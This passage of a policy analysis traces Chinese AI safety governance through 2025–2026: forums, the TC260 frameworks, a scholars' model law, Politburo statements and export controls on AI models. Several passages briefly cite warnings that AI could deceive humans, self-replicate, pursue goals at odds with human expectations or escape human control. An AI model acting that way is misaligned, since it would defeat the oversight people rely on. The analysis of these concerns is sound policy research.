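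Selective reporting is a weaker explanation for the lack of a dedicated session, because the titles of the seven main and thematic AI forums come from the programme, not from press coverage. State media were also not generally reluctant to cover the subject, as Fan's 2024 article in China Daily shows, and they reported on the sustainable development initiative, which was a statement of intent rather than a technical achievement. If the forum had produced a comparable declaration on AI safety, at least one outlet would probably have covered it. So the organisers seem to have given safety a small place at the forum, which press coverage then understated.

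### Two documents from elsewhere that week

The most detailed Chinese proposals on AI safety that week came from a technical committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, not from the ZGC Forum. The committee released a draft guide to future AI safety standards on 27 March, the day the forum opened. The ministry had set up the committee in December 2024, with a working group on safety and governance. According to Concordia AI, the draft covers companies' ability to govern AI, the security of infrastructure, networks, data, models and applications, and the use of AI to defend against security threats.

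Several of the planned standards are relevant to frontier AI risk. One group concerns interpretability, or how a model arrives at its output. Others would sort AI systems by level of risk, set out how organisations should manage those risks, and cover the safety of AI agents. The committee planned to finish the standards within two to three years, by about 2028. Concordia AI considers this timetable promising, and it is more concrete than anything in the reported speeches.

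The guide was a draft plan for writing standards and imposed no legal requirements. The committee is responsible for industry standards, which rank below national ones. Under China's Standardization Law, only national standards can be mandatory, and industry standards are voluntary. A company could therefore ignore a finished standard on agent safety unless a regulator or customer demanded compliance.

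Two days later, a group of scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released version 3.0 of its AI Model Law, a complete draft of a general AI law, which China did not have. They released it at the third AI Rule of Law Forum in Guangzhou, in southern China, not at the ZGC Forum. The two events are easy to confuse because they were close in date and both had "new quality productive forces" in their themes. A research association of the China Law Society hosted the Guangzhou forum and a local university's law school organised it, according to PCPD's *Promoting AI Security* (2025), a notice from Hong Kong's privacy regulator, which sent a speaker.

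The scholars kept a licensing system for high-risk uses of AI from earlier versions. The main addition on safety is protection for whistleblowers, in Article 70. Developers, providers and users of AI would have to set up internal channels for reporting serious harm, security risks and breaches of the law, and central government departments would need their own channels. Institutions that retaliated against a whistleblower would face penalties. The violations covered include deliberately distorting safety assessment results. Protecting people who report this would address a weakness in China's registration system. Developers test their own models, so an employee may be the only person able to tell the authorities that a company has falsified a test.

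Other articles would require public bodies that develop or use AI to set up ethics reviews, and require AI that runs directly on users' devices to be more transparent and secure. Article 24 would require the government to review its AI rules and change or abolish any that hinder innovation or compromise safety. The review could lead to stricter or looser rules, depending on who carried it out. The scholars also favoured open-source developers, who could train models on copyrighted online material unless its creators opted out.

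*让知产力绽放新质生产力|智能向善的新解法* (Yang, 2025), a legal journalist's article on the release, shows that some Chinese lawyers wanted to put development first. Fan Mingzhi, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Yang's readers to overcome their "kitchen knife fear", since a criminal can misuse a knife but most people use one to make dinner. For Fan, the greatest risk was failing to develop AI at all. His comparison works for misuse, where the danger comes from the person using the tool, but much less well for the autonomous systems Sifakis described, which would act on their own.

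The Model Law has no legal force. Concordia AI calls it influential as an expert recommendation, but it is not a government draft.

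## Official policy on AI safety and open source since the meeting

On 25 April 2025, less than four weeks after the ZGC Forum closed, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping told the session that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. He called for faster work on laws, policies and ethical guidelines, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. He also said that AI could be a "global public good" and stressed the need to help developing countries build their own capacity.

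According to Concordia AI, the Chinese government had not used either of these phrases about AI before. The three systems were probably the more important addition, because the Third Plenum in 2024 had mentioned only unspecified "oversight systems". Governments also use monitoring, early warning and emergency response for floods and epidemics. These systems are meant to limit the damage from accidents, on the assumption that some will happen, whereas China's registration tests check a model before its release.

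Xi also made familiar calls for self-reliance in advanced chips, more use of AI in industry, and support through tax incentives and government procurement. The official summary did not mention generative AI or AGI, and the guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a computer vision expert who had rarely discussed large models in public. It is therefore hard to tell whether the leaders had frontier AI risk in mind.

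The session placed no duties on developers, and the measures that followed that year were modest. On 22 September, TC260 released guidelines for AI emergency response, the closest match to Xi's request. They explain how to classify, grade and respond to AI incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* also covers an AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law, which created no new binding obligations for developers.

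### WAIC in July 2025

Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 WAIC in Shanghai on 26 July. He said that humans should always control AI and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. In its conference newsletter, *Special Edition*, Concordia AI wrote that the public summary of his speech was very similar to that of his 2024 speech.

The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. The safety proposals include shared platforms for testing AI systems, whose results other countries would recognise, and a global framework for sharing information about threats. For open source, the plan proposes a "compliance system" and technical safety guidelines for developer communities. These proposals are mainly for governments. They were issued in the conference's name, and no government body is publicly responsible for carrying them out.

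CnAISDA presented a revised version of the December 2024 AI Safety Commitments at a three-hour session on development and safety, the first of WAIC's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. Five more companies had signed, bringing the total to 22. The revision added promises to prevent risks "in frontier fields", to assess the abuse of AI in high-risk situations more thoroughly and to take part in international discussions. It does not define the frontier risks, and it omits the original references to agents and embodied AI. The think tank behind the commitments, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), also published 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to show what any one company was doing.

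The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more precise framework, which sets warning levels and "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. They also tested 18 large models against these limits and published the results in a technical report. However, developers were free to ignore the framework because it did not come from a regulator.

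Some well-connected speakers were also more direct than the official texts. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Zheng said that once AI was in charge of its own training, it could develop beyond what humans can predict and control. He had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before, and it is not known whether he raised this with the Politburo in April.

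Others in official circles were less worried. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted loss of control as a risk of AGI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. The same issue covers an official white paper on arms control that warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but did not discuss biological weapons or cyberattacks.

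### The 2026 ZGC Forum and Xi's speech in Shanghai

At a Politburo session on future technologies in general in January 2026, Xi raised the danger of losing control. There is little sign that this led to more attention to safety at the ZGC Forum two months later. The core AI forum was on open source, and no forum on AI safety is known from the 2026 programme, though a smaller session may have gone unreported.

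On 3 April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains that the measures build on a 2023 system in which institutions are mainly responsible for reviewing their own work.

Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time in July 2026 and gave the keynote speech. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, includes two readings of what he said about safety. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that it was his first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) as a risk specific to AI. The usual official word, "controllable", can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy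 Eurasia Group noted that Xi gave prominence to "inherent and secondary" risks and to the need for early warning. Leaders had usually left safety until the end of their remarks or mentioned it only in passing.

Lu's explanation is that safety seemed a distant problem when Chinese models lagged, and became more pressing as they approached the frontier. The timing fits, since the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its powerful Kimi K3 model during the same conference. The timing also fits a less flattering explanation that Lu allows for, which is that a country that wants to lead global AI governance has to talk about the risks that worry other countries. Arcesati doubted that Chinese leaders were concerned about alignment in the way international safety researchers are. An essay published the day before the speech in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, treated human control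 more broadly, as the preservation of human judgement and power.

At the conference, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a year after Li had proposed it. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that the Shanghai-based organisation aims to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries. This makes it mainly a development body, although China also wants it to coordinate governance. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China thought it made a better offer than China's earlier attempts at technology governance bodies, which had not been very successful, but wanted to see a broader range of countries join.

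### What the September 2026 documents mean for developers

By 10 September 2026 China's AI regulator had issued its own warning about the risks of losing control of AI and of combining AI with biology, according to a newsletter headline from Concordia AI. This was a change from the spring of 2025, when Chinese regulations and standards barely addressed AI-enabled biological risk outside TC260's framework. It is not clear that the warning required anything of developers.

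TC260 released version 3.0 of that framework four days later, under the guidance of the CAC. In its preface, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI models as beginning to improve themselves at an accelerating rate. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of AI development will go beyond what humans can predict and control, a concern close to Zheng's warning the year before. It also warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale.

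The framework divides risks into three categories, two of which use the same Chinese terms as Xi's speech:

- inherent risks (内生), which come from the technology itself
- application risks (应用), which come from how people use it
- secondary risks (衍生), which follow from its wider effects

Application risks take up about six pages of the Chinese text, inherent risks three and secondary risks two. This is a crude measure, but it fits Lu's observation that China concentrates on application safety and makes only modest demands on the underlying models.

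Separate guidelines cover people who develop models, build applications, run them and use them. The part for model developers is only about two pages long, while an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents is about nine. Another appendix sets out principles for grading risks. *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), in *China Daily*, also focused on agents and presented the framework as a Chinese government document. Like version 1.0, the framework has no legal force, although the Carnegie Endowment wrote that version 2.0, from 2025, could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

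China still did not want to slow AI down. When the head of the American company Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Later that month, Xi and President Trump agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. As in April 2025, the emphasis was on warning and response rather than restraint.

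The language became stronger in November, when *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who considers this the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning may reflect only the journal's own view, and *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown either.

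### Open source and the draft export controls

The government continued to support open source throughout this period but began to attach conditions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Xi still repeated China's commitment to open source in his WAIC speech that month. Schaefer said companies might abandon open source anyway because larger models cost more to train, so developers need more revenue, and because more capable models are more dangerous to release.

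Chinese companies also had reasons to keep releasing open models. Open release attracts investors and potential staff, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says that companies with few chips struggle to serve many users while training their next model. Public weights let other companies serve some of those users. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers also have a safety argument, because cybersecurity teams can inspect an open model and adapt it for defence. Fu Ying had made a similar argument in Paris in February 2025.

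On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. Exporters may not sell prohibited technologies abroad and need a licence to sell restricted ones. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restrictions would cover AI models with more than two trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. DeepSeek's R1, whose weights are already public, has 671 billion parameters, well below that limit.

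The commerce ministry's explanation, as reported by Xinhua, turns on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. For a restricted model, the rules would work as follows:

- If foreign customers use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, the controls do not apply.
- If the developer publishes it as open source, or runs it in its own cloud abroad, it can get an automatic licence.
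- If the developer installs it on other servers abroad, it generally needs an ordinary licence.

Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. The ministry said exporters with automatic licences could usually go ahead as soon as they had filed. A developer could therefore still publish a very large model, but the government would know about it first and could later make the licence harder to get without creating a new system.

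An interim rule took effect at once and applies until the final list is in force. MOFCOM's official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires exporters to register before they sell a listed technology abroad or license it for foreign use, and to name the recipient, country, purpose and expected value. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with state television and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). That was six days after the announcement, so registration does not seem to have delayed them much.

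The ministry gave safety as its first reason for the AI controls. It wants to ban exports of AI technology that generates and modifies malicious code, and to restrict technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. It is less clear how the rules would treat a general-purpose model that can do both. If such a model counted only as a restricted technology, its developer could get an automatic licence to publish the weights for anyone to download.

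Protecting Chinese industry was plainly another motive. The same draft adds 12 solar technologies, which have nothing to do with AI safety. Experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the revision would help prevent "the outflow of core technologies". The ministry also promised easier terms for some exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, so access to Chinese technology became a reason to join.

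### The ZGC Forum and WAIC compared

The two events in 2025 were four months apart and differed a great deal in how they treated safety:

| | ZGC Forum, March 2025 | WAIC, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Science and technology in general | AI |
| Most senior Chinese speaker | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | Premier Li Qiang |
| Forums on AI safety and governance | None of the seven main and thematic AI forums | 16, and one of the main sessions |
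| Documents on AI safety | None known | Action plan, revised company commitments, laboratory risk framework |

Chance could explain part of the gap. About 14 per cent of WAIC's forums in 2024 were about safety or governance. If each AI forum in Beijing had the same chance of being about safety, a programme of seven would include none about one time in three, so one year's programme is weak evidence. But the ZGC Forum had about 20 AI forums between 2023 and 2025 and apparently none on safety, which would happen only about one time in twenty.

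A change in national policy between March and July 2025 is not a good explanation either. The April Politburo session fell between the two events, but WAIC had almost as many safety forums in 2024 as in 2025. Official language on risk had also become stronger by March 2026, yet the ZGC Forum chose open source as the subject of its core AI forum that month.

What the organisations that attend both events do is better evidence. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the NDRC both host the ZGC Forum. At WAIC in 2025, the science minister spoke about AI governance, one of his deputies discussed safety with Geoffrey Hinton, and an NDRC official called for international cooperation on frontier safety. The same official publicly confirmed for the first time that CnAISDA had government support. Several of CnAISDA's founding members are in Beijing, yet it held its first major public event in Shanghai.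 These organisations evidently wanted to speak about safety and chose to do so at WAIC.

That choice has practical reasons. The ZGC Forum's seven hosts do not include the foreign ministry, which handles AI diplomacy, or the CAC. A vice foreign minister took part in WAIC's 2025 ministerial meeting, attended by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and the CAC issued an initiative on AI agents at the 2026 conference. The ZGC Forum had visitors from more than 100 countries, but WAIC attracted the leading safety researchers. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both spoke there in 2025, and in the same week they signed a statement with Andrew Yao and Fu Ying warning that future AI systems may deceive humans and escape their control.

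The difference therefore looks more like a division of roles than a disagreement over policy, although the government does not seem to have announced such a division. Officials also address safety with domestic audiences, as when TC260 released Framework 3.0 at a national cybersecurity event in the eastern city of Jinan.
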